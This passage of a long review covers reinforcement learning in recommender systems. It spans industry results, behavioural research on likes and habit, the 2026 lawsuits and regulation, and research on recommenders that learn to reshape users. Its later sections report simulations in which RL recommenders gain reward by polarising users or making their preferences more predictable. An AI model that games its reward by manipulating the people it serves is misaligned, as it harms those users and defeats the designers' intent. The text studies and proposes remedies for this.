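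Kuaishou has tried using a reward without retraining its recommender. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a reward model that steers the generator, as it builds each suggestion for a live-stream feed, towards those users are likely to click. Watch time rose by 0.689% in two weeks. The engineers chose clicks because follows and gifts are too rare to predict reliably. Although the reward guides a generator, it is still the next click, as in Yahoo's news experiment of 2009.

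*Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports the newest live result, from a test in September and October 2026 on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace. A generative model trained with guidance from several teacher models raised the value of sales by 3.4% over the existing generative model (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 6.1%). This result doesn't isolate a benefit from RL either.

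### Why full RL is still hard

None of these systems does all three things that a full RL recommender would do: learn from live users, explore freely, and plan as far ahead as the company cares about.

Planning far ahead makes the reward noisy. A Kuaishou user who watches 60 videos gets ten sets of weights, but her return provides only one number, hours or days later. That number also depends on the weekend, the news and how much she usually uses the app. Cai and colleagues reduce the noise by dividing the actual time between visits by the predicted time, and they train separate policies for heavy and light users so that heavy users don't dominate. They also left a standard RL algorithm out of the live test because its training was unstable.

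Exploration exposes real people to bad recommendations, so companies mostly train on old logs. A system trained this way can badly overestimate the value of an action that the logs rarely contain. This may be why Facebook's notification policy improved once it could learn from its own decisions. Meta's cap of 8% and YouTube's cap on the probability ratio limit the damage from such errors, but they also limit how much the new policy can improve on the old one.

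Simulators would solve both problems if they were accurate. Li and colleagues' method increased watch time per session more than sixfold compared with an ordinary ranking model in a simulator they built from public Kuaishou data, but the gain on the real short-video feed was 0.131%. Simulators can also be too pessimistic. RecoMind's simulator predicted a 9.1% rise in longer views, while the live test showed a rise of 15.81%. Logged behaviour contains little information about how people would respond to a feed that nobody has shown them, which is the information most needed for an RL policy.

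### Predicted long-term signals

Many firms look for something they can observe today that predicts whether a user will come back. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe how Pinterest does this. They studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers started with 174 measures of behaviour and looked for those that distinguished this group.

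Saving images, following links from one image to the next (which the engineers call a "rabbit hole") and exploring varied topics in depth predicted that a person would return. Light browsing across many topics predicted a lower chance of return once the researchers allowed for how much each person had seen, although it had predicted a higher chance before that adjustment.

Pinterest turned these findings into labels for its ordinary prediction models. For each recommendation, one label adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots in the rest of the session, with later ones counted for less:

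$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, r_{t+i}.$$

This is a return, so predicting it means estimating a value function for the existing recommender. Ranking by the prediction is a policy improvement step, much like the one in Meta's advertising system. Unlike TD learning, which relies partly on its own later predictions, Pinterest's models learn from sums they have already observed. Pinterest gives up planning across visits to get stable training that works with its existing software. Engineers can test a new label in about two days, down from three weeks under their previous setup.

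In tests on Pinterest's homepage, labels based on downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and total time by 0.10%. Another label, which rewards engagement with topics outside a user's established interests, raised saves by 0.42%. Pinterest has deployed the approach on its homepage and in search, related images and notifications.

A behaviour can predict return visits without causing them, which is the weakness of this approach. Someone who already likes Pinterest will probably save more images and come back sooner, so encouraging another person to save images may not bring her back. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking deeper actions, longer sessions and faster return is observational. Their live tests are better evidence but lasted only about a month.

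In one of those tests, Pinterest began to penalise images that people opened for less than a second. The homepage's overall numbers improved, but over a longer period engagement and retention fell among less active users. A quick look was less often a sign of disappointment for these users, so the engineers lowered their limit to half a second, and the trend turned positive for both less active and more active users.

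## The user as reward learner: variable rewards, habit and the law

People who use recommender systems also learn from rewards. Someone whose holiday photo gets forty likes may post again sooner because of them, as Thorndike's law of effect would predict. Critics often compare apps to slot machines, and juries, legislators and regulators have begun to act on similar ideas. The comparison implies that people learn from likes, that unpredictable rewards are especially hard to give up, and that the result is an addiction. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the other two.

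### Schedules of reinforcement

In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner reported years of experiments, mostly on pigeons that pecked a disc for grain. Only some pecks earned grain, and the schedule determined which. Ratio schedules depend on the number of responses, while interval schedules depend on the time since the last reward.

| Schedule | Example of the rule | Typical behaviour |
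|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every 50th peck pays | Fast runs, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | One peck in 50 pays on average, unpredictably | Fast and steady, with few pauses |
| Fixed interval | The first peck after a minute pays | Slow at first, then faster as the minute ends |
| Variable interval | The first peck after an unpredictable wait pays | Moderate and steady |

On a fixed ratio of 50, a pigeon that has just eaten is 50 pecks away from its next grain, so it rests. On a variable ratio, any peck might bring grain, so no moment is a particularly good time to stop. Pecking twice as fast also brings twice as much grain on a ratio schedule, but hardly any more on an interval schedule.

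Animals that are rewarded only occasionally also take longer to give up when the rewards end. One explanation is that the change is harder to detect. Suppose a machine pays on one press in ten, at random. A run of 20 unpaid presses has a probability of $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, so it's weak evidence that the machine has stopped paying. The run has to reach 29 before its probability falls below 5%. If the machine had paid on every press, one failure would be enough to raise suspicion. The psychologist Abram Amsel proposed instead that animals that are sometimes rewarded after a failure learn to keep going when frustrated.

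Different activities in apps resemble different reinforcement schedules. Checking for messages is closest to a variable-interval schedule, because checking twice as often doesn't make friends write more. Scrolling through a feed is closer to a variable-ratio schedule, because each new post might be a good one and faster scrolling reaches more of them. The slot machine comparison therefore fits scrolling better than checking an inbox.

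### What designers said

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied machine gambling in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Regular players told her they played less to win than to stay in "the zone", a state in which time, money and other people faded away. Her explanation includes unpredictable payouts, but she also emphasises speed, solitude and the lack of natural stopping points. These features resemble autoplay and infinite scroll more than they resemble likes.

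B. J. Fogg, who founded Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, taught many future app designers. In his model, people act when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide, so a designer can encourage an action by making it easier or by sending a well-timed notification. Variable rewards, which Fogg's model doesn't mention, are central to Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014), a manual for designers that describes a cycle of trigger, action, variable reward and investment. The investment might be uploading photos or adding friends, which gives the user more reason to come back.

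Some designers have said they used these ideas. *Citizens Versus the Internet* reports that Jonathan Badeen, a cofounder of the dating app Tinder, acknowledged that behaviourist research on reinforcement had inspired its algorithms. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in 2017 that likes and comments were meant to give users a small "dopamine hit".

This is evidence of what designers intended, but *Hooked* relies mostly on case studies to argue that the technique works. A direct test would give two groups of users the same number of likes, one at regular times and the other at irregular times, and compare how often they came back. Likes arrive irregularly even without a designer's help, because other people decide when to give them. A company can also find a habit-forming pattern through A/B tests without knowing any psychology.

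### Posting for likes

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people learn from likes by analysing over a million posts by about 4,000 people. They treated posting as pressing a lever that is always available and asked how long a person waits before the next press. Their model adapts a theory of how hard animals work for food. After each post, the user compares the likes she received, $R$, with two costs:

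$$\delta = R - \frac{C}{\tau} - \bar{R}\,\tau.$$

Here $\tau$ is the time since her previous post, $C$ is how much effort posting costs her, and $\bar{R}$ is her running estimate of the average reward rate. The term $C/\tau$ makes posting in quick succession costly, and $\bar{R}\,\tau$ is the reward she could have earned while she waited. For a given $\bar{R}$, the wait with the best result is the one where the two costs balance at the margin:

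$$\frac{C}{\tau^2} = \bar{R}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau^* = \sqrt{C/\bar{R}}.$$

If $C$ is 4 and $\bar{R}$ is 1, with time in days, the best wait is two days. If the reward rate quadruples, the best wait falls to one day.

The simulated user learns this by trial and error. Her waits vary at random around a typical length. When she waits longer than last time, she shortens her typical wait if $\delta$ is negative and lengthens it if $\delta$ is positive. She also updates her estimate of the reward rate with $\bar{R} \leftarrow \bar{R} + \alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is her learning rate.

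On Instagram, the model described about 70% of 2,039 users better than a model in which likes had no effect. People waited about 18% (roughly 8 hours) less between posts when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. The difference was 8% on a men's fashion forum, 16% on a women's fashion forum and 18% on a gardening forum.

Such data can mislead, because a holiday may give someone both better photos and more reasons to post. The estimated reward rate also depends partly on the user's earlier posting times. Lindström and colleagues therefore also checked the raw likes, which helped predict the wait before the next post even after allowing for earlier waits.

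Their experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. In a 25-minute session, 176 paid participants could post memes as often as they wanted. The likes seemed to come from other participants, but the researchers controlled them. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce. The effect is modest, given that the average number of likes differed by a factor of three. People with more Instagram followers were less affected by the number of likes, which matches the Instagram data.

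Lindström and colleagues conclude that their results support the popular picture of social media as a Skinner box, the chamber in which Skinner's animals pressed levers for food. But they varied the number of likes, not their predictability, so the results don't support the more specific comparison with slot machines. They also measured only posting, while people spend much of their time on these apps scrolling and watching. The researchers say their data can't settle whether heavy use is addictive.

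### Likes and outrage

Likes may also affect what people post. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) used a program trained on 26,000 labelled tweets to identify moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The rest, a less political group, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had dragged off a plane.

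When likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, she expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. Someone who usually writes four outraged tweets a day would write about 4.1. The estimate allows for how often she tweets, how many followers she has and how much feedback her other tweets get. The effect was smaller for people who had been on Twitter longer, as one would expect if they had already learned what their followers reward.

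Both groups expressed more outrage after getting more feedback than usual, which fits learning from prediction errors. Only the political group expressed less outrage after getting less feedback than usual. In two experiments with 240 people in total, positive feedback also encouraged outrage.

Users also copy the people around them. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage is more common, people were less sensitive to likes when deciding whether to express it. They may overestimate the outrage they are copying. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they felt when they wrote a message, and found that readers consistently thought the writers were angrier than they were.

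The 2021 study's senior author, Molly Crockett, called the amplification of outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model", according to the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*. The study's evidence doesn't establish this, because likes come from other users and the researchers did not vary how Twitter ranked its feed.

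### Wanting, liking and self-control

A person can work for a reward without enjoying it much. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the motivation to get a reward, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, as human babies do, so researchers can measure liking without making the rats work for food. When Berridge and Terry Robinson removed nearly all the dopamine from parts of rats' brains, the rats would no longer feed themselves, but they responded to sugar in their mouths with as much apparent pleasure as before. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels went after sugar more eagerly but didn't seem to like it more.

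Clicks, watch time and return visits are closer to measures of wanting than of liking. Thorndike's behavioural definition of satisfaction also can't distinguish the two. However, the direct evidence that wanting and liking differ comes mostly from studies of food and drugs, and it doesn't show that a video feed increases wanting in the way that Robinson and Berridge think addictive drugs do.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested the related idea that people who use their phones more than they would like to should welcome help in using them less. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

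One group could earn $50 for each hour by which they reduced their average daily use over three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, they still used their apps for 19 minutes a day less than people who had not received the offer over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This suggests that current use builds a habit. Another group could set their own daily limits for each app, with no financial incentive, and reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

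The economists estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends two and a half hours a day on these apps, that is about 45 minutes. The estimate depends on their economic model, unlike the reductions in use, which they measured directly. The volunteers had agreed to let researchers monitor their phones, so they may have been more worried about their habits than most people. The experiment also doesn't identify which features cause the problem. Irregular likes, boredom and having a phone always within reach could all contribute.

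### Objections to "addiction" and "dopamine"

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals in psychiatry lists social media addiction as a disorder, although the World Health Organization's manual includes gaming disorder. Many studies instead use questionnaires adapted from research on other addictions, with items about neglecting other activities or having cravings. Such scales can easily mislead. When Liam Satchell and colleagues (2021) reworded several of them to ask about spending time with friends offline, 69% of respondents were classed as addicted to their friends under the usual scoring rules.

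Invoking dopamine adds little to the argument. Dopamine neurons also respond to unexpected fruit juice, so a response to a like would only show that the like was rewarding or surprising. Heavy use isn't always harmful. Scientific American (2026) notes evidence that young people who use social media in moderation have higher well-being than those who don't use it at all, though this comparison can't show that the apps cause the difference.

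These are good reasons to avoid the word "addiction", but the evidence of self-control problems still stands. Someone who loses sleep to an app she wishes she used less has a problem, whether or not a psychiatrist would call it an addiction. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, accepted a similar point in 2026 when he testified in Los Angeles that problematic use is real but different from clinical addiction.

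### The trials

Mosseri testified in the first of thousands of American lawsuits over addictive design to reach a jury. The plaintiff, known as K.G.M., started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyer called the apps "digital casinos" and argued that the companies had spaced out dopamine-triggering stimuli to make users dependent, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction*. On 25 March 2026 the jury voted 10–2 for K.G.M. and awarded her $6 million. It found that Meta and Google were negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had failed to warn users of the risks.

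In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta and Google have both appealed. The verdict concerns one young woman, and the jurors didn't have to decide how much of her depression and anxiety came from unpredictable rewards and how much came from other features, such as beauty filters.

K.G.M.'s lawsuit was the first of several test cases, which courts use to judge how similar claims might fare. The next ones ended without a verdict. One plaintiff settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube and then dropped her claims against Meta, while two others settled with all four companies (The Straits Times, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*, 2026). The first school district chosen for trial also settled. The next test trials are due to begin in March 2027 (Novak Jones, *Snap settles with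 two teens during trial*, 2026).

States have sued as well. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about young users' safety, and the company was ordered to pay $375 million. A judge later added $567 million for teenage mental health and required new safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Ordered To Pay $25 Billion Over Misleading Claims, User Data Scandal*. (The $25 billion penalty comes from a separate privacy case.)

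A larger case brought by a group of states went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Meta had tried to stop it by appealing under Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, but an appeals court dismissed the appeal, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their mental well-being. Meta settled after eight days.

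The settlement covers nearly every state and is worth up to $17.1 billion. A separate deal with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

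- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications during school hours or from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., by default
- no visible counts of likes or reactions
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised

Hiding like counts removes the kind of reward that Lindström and colleagues studied. The time limits reduce use regardless of its cause.

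The effect of time limits on Meta's apps depends on whether rival apps are limited too. Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?* describes a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* that used phone records from 1,803 teenagers. Meta's apps accounted for about a fifth of their social media time. A two-hour limit on those apps would have affected 7.7% of the teenagers, while a limit across all five platforms studied would have affected 63.1%. Two of the researchers have been expert witnesses in social media lawsuits.

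To deal with this, the settlement makes $5 billion of the payment conditional on similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, says she has found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok has since made a deal with Alabama that pays the state $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with the company.

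### Laws on addictive feeds

Some states have legislated instead of suing. In 2024 New York and California passed laws that require parental consent before a platform shows minors an "addictive feed". In 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand while the case continued, but blocked a provision on hiding like counts because it probably violated free speech rights. Meta accepted a similar restriction a year later in its settlement.

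California went further in September 2026 with Assembly Bill 1709, which bans addictive feeds and autoplay for users under 16 from 1 January 2027. Google, Meta and TikTok sued on 4 November, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment and Section 230. No court had ruled on the challenges by 6 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*.

The law defines an addictive feed as one that selects or ranks user-generated posts using information about the user or her device. That covers X's weighted predictions and YouTube's REINFORCE system, but it would also cover a feed that used the same information to show people less of what they overuse. A feed that showed everyone the latest posts in order would not count, even if its rewards were unpredictable. This definition is easier to enforce than one based on compulsion, but it means the law regulates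 personalisation rather than addictiveness.

### The European case against TikTok

The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok in February 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In February 2026 it issued its first preliminary finding on addictive design, which objected to infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations. The Commission also said that users could easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, it wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

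A second finding, on 6 November 2026, concerns what the feed shows. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos TikTok recommends, which can be harmful if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. A system could produce this pattern by predicting only the user's next response, without long-term planning.

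Neither finding is final. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Both cases rest on a platform's duties to assess and reduce the risks of its design. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) traces these duties to Articles 34 and 35 of the Act. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that the design harmed a particular person, as K.G.M.'s lawyers had to.

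## When a recommender gains a reason to change its users

Sutton and Barto close the 2018 edition of their standard RL textbook with a warning about reward. They write that anyone who has worked with RL has probably seen a system find an unexpected way to collect a lot of it. Sometimes this is a neat solution to the problem, but in other cases it violates something the designer never thought to specify. They compare such systems to the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which fetches water until it causes a flood.

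Designers usually find a reward by trial and error, adjusting it until they like what the system learns. A reward describes the goal only indirectly, so nobody knows how well the system will match the designer's wishes until it has finished learning. Sutton and Barto therefore ask for particular care when a system acts in the real world and people can't check its actions first or easily interrupt it. They say education and healthcare are hard to simulate because they depend on how people behave. Recommendation is hard to simulate for the same reason, though their book's section on it treats return visits simply as a sign of success.

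Barto was blunter in March 2025, when he and Sutton won the Turing Award. "Releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice," he told the Financial Times, according to Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment*. He compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it. heise's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments* reports that he also objected to profit as the motive. He was talking about AI companies in general. Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) reports that both men think current fears about AI are overblown.

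### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a more specific argument about recommenders in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) explain in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, he was concerned about systems that treat recommendation as an MDP and solve it with RL. The argument has three premises:

1. The system learns to maximise clicks over a long period.
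2. Its recommendations change what users want and believe.
3. Predictable users click more, because the system can more easily find things they will click on.

If all three are true, the system can earn more reward by making its users predictable, and a good enough learner will find out how. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) states that a recommender can do well by making users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to their tastes.

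The argument doesn't require the system to understand people. YouTube's REINFORCE method needs no model of how users change, yet it could still benefit from changing them. "Predictable" here means that the system can reliably find something the user will click, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but brings in no reward.

The first premise holds, to varying degrees, for the RL systems at YouTube, Meta and Kuaishou, but not for many other feeds, including any that rank posts only by the user's predicted next response.

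### A worked example

Suppose a recommender can show one of two items at each step. Users click on the balanced item with probability 0.45, and it doesn't change them. They click on the provocative item with probability 0.30, but half the time it turns the user into someone who clicks on such items with probability 0.90.

Over one step, the balanced item wins by 0.45 to 0.30. Over five steps, showing it every time earns 5 × 0.45 = 2.25 clicks. If the system instead shows the provocative item once and then whichever item is best for that user, it earns

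$$0.30 + 4 \times (0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.45) = 3.0.$$

The provocative item already earns more over two steps, 0.975 compared with 0.90. With discounting, it earns more over five steps whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.41. The system doesn't have to identify which users have changed, because showing everyone the provocative item at every step earns 3.34.

The reward does not penalise this policy. The user's click rate has doubled, which the company would normally take as a sign that the feed suits her better.

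Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes a learner's incentive to show the provocative item to a new user, but it doesn't prevent the learner from changing her. If the learner picks between the two items at random one time in ten, it shows her the provocative item in 5% of steps, and each showing has a 50% chance of turning her. Once she has turned, the learner shows her provocative items because she clicks on them. After 100 steps, its random choices have turned 92% of its users.

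### Incentives that a change of algorithm can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that are supposed to optimise only for the next step. A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. The algorithm can change what existing users like or who uses the site, for example by driving away people with unusual tastes. The researchers don't consider such shifts bad in themselves. For example, a collision alarm that works well changes its own data because drivers brake.

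They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance. A present incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little data or skill.

One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

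| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now and a whole point less at the next step, so a learner with $\gamma = 0$ should defect. Cooperating is like showing the provocative item, since it gives up reward now for a better situation later.

Ordinary REINFORCE with $\gamma = 0$ defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner was still optimising only its immediate reward. Selection favoured learners whose past cooperation had put them in a good situation.

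Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ also went wrong, even without selection. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. A learner that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates just after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects just after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Its estimates don't separate the effect of the current move from that of the previous one, so cooperating can look as good as defecting.

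These results matter for companies that think a short horizon makes their recommender safe. A/B testing selects among versions in a similar way, though far more slowly, so it could also reveal an incentive that the ranking model itself can't respond to.

They also built a simulated news site. Showing users an article always made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when accuracy was below that. This suggests that only fairly strong learners found the incentive.

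### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans gave the problem the name user tampering. They analysed it with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show how a system's decisions affect its reward. In the intended path, a recommendation affects the user's recorded clicks, which determine the reward. Their diagram adds a second path through the user's opinions:

$$\text{recommendation} \rightarrow \text{opinions} \rightarrow \text{later clicks} \rightarrow \text{reward}.$$

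The system can't observe users' opinions, but the problem still has to include them because they affect what users click. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

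Tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by affecting users' opinions. A system "exploits" tampering if its policy differs in at least one situation from the one it would have learned if recommendations couldn't change opinions. This definition is precise but hard to apply to a real platform, because nobody can train a recommender on people whose opinions never change. It is also broad enough to include a music app that plays jazz early on because listeners grow to like it.

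Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a Q-learning system that made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research finding that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, though they describe their version as greatly simplified.

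The system learned a three-stage strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested the user with centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter, it mostly showed the left-wing user right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed her left-wing articles, which she now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrist articles to the centrist, whom it could not polarise. The system also used this strategy with four users who had not been part of its training.

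The arithmetic is the same as in the worked example. Suppose each right-wing article raises the left-wing user's 40% click rate on left-wing articles by a tenth of its current value. Showing her 30 left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks. Showing her six right-wing articles first would raise that rate to about 71%, and with 24 left-wing articles after them the session would earn 6 × 0.1 + 24 × 0.71 = 17.6 clicks.

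A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards in the simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that Q-learning kept tampering when a less manipulative policy would have done about as well. But the crude policy also showed about three opposing articles by chance, so it may have benefited from the same polarisation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much reward a system would lose by not tampering with users.

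### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

A company would ideally know how a recommender will change people before it deploys it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate this from existing logs:

1. Train a neural network on past sessions to infer a user's current preferences from what she was shown and what she chose.
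2. Have it predict her choice from a list that the new recommender would show.
3. Add this simulated choice to her history, infer her preferences again, and repeat.

The method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. It also depends on logs from varied recommenders, because it has to predict responses to feeds that users have never seen.

The company must then decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good changes. They pick reference points that seem reasonably safe and penalise the system for moving away from them. One is the user's initial preferences. Another is the preferences she would develop with a random feed, which they call natural preference shifts. If $u_t$ stands for her preferences at time $t$, the reward becomes

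$$r(u_t) + \nu_1\, r(u_0) + \nu_2\, r(u_t^{\text{random}}),$$

where each term is the value of the item she chose as judged by one set of preferences, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights. An item that she likes only because the system has changed her scores well on the first term and badly on the others.

They tested this on simulated users, with both weights set to 1:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
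|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

RL raised engagement by 31% over the short-sighted recommender by pushing users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Judged by users' original preferences, the results had slightly negative value. The penalty reversed this but reduced RL's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary short-sighted recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but few companies would. When they trained both versions of RL on the learned model of users instead of the true one, the penalty reduced engagement by 14%.

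Choosing the weights is difficult too. In the worked example, suppose the company gives double weight to the clicks the user would have made with her initial preferences. Over five steps, the provocative strategy scores 3.0 + 2 × 1.8 = 6.6 and the balanced one scores 2.25 + 2 × 2.25 = 6.75, so the penalty works. Over eight steps or more, the provocative strategy scores higher again, because a turned user still adds slightly more to the score per step than an unturned one, and over enough steps this makes up for the score lost while turning her.

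A random feed isn't neutral either, since it reflects whatever the platform hosts. In the example, choosing between the two items at random would turn 68% of users by the fifth step. If the penalty were based on that feed, much of the damage would count as natural.

### Short horizons and path-specific objectives

The simplest remedy is to stop the system from planning ahead. This removes the direct incentive in the worked example, but it also removes the benefits of planning, such as avoiding clips that make people leave. The system can still change people by accident, as Carroll and colleagues' short-sighted recommender did.

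Farquhar and colleagues instead let the system plan ahead but don't reward it for the effects of changing users. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are an example. An ordinary learner chooses the action $a$ that maximises the return $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is how the delicate part develops after that action. A learner with a path-specific objective maximises

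$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $\bar a$ is a default action, such as a random recommendation. The calculation includes everything the action does except its effect on the user's preferences.

If the calculation in the worked example keeps the user's preferences fixed at their current state, the provocative item is worth 0.30 + 4 × 0.45 = 2.10 and the balanced one is worth 2.25. The balanced item is worth more over any number of steps, so this objective doesn't have the penalty's problem with long horizons.

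Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing in the way on the short path. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With the path-specific objective, the robot takes the long path, unless the person falls in anyway, in which case it takes the short one. A recommender with this objective would likewise keep serving provocative items to a user whose tastes had already shifted toward them, whatever caused the shift.

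They also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating users' interests as delicate but allowing the recommender to influence their loyalty. The method slowed the change in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Interests still changed because the simulated users come to like whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

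Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that a system with no incentive to change it is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable because these preferences already withstand pressure from many directions. But if the content someone finds most interesting also radicalises her, a system that only tries to interest her will still radicalise her.

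The second difficulty is that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify how much of an action's effect comes from changing the user's preferences. The designer also needs a model of how those preferences would have developed otherwise, or strong assumptions about how they would have.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a less demanding remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners between separate groups of users so that no learner benefits from its own past influence. It worked well in their simple tests but not on the simulated news site. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the news site experiment, swapping reduced the change in users' interests at first but increased it later, because it also made the recommender more accurate.

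### Which preferences count

All these remedies treat some version of the user's preferences as the right one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that there may be no neutral choice. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her some.

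They extend the MDP by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which the system can influence. A designer can then judge each step by the user's preferences at the time or by those she had at the start:

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

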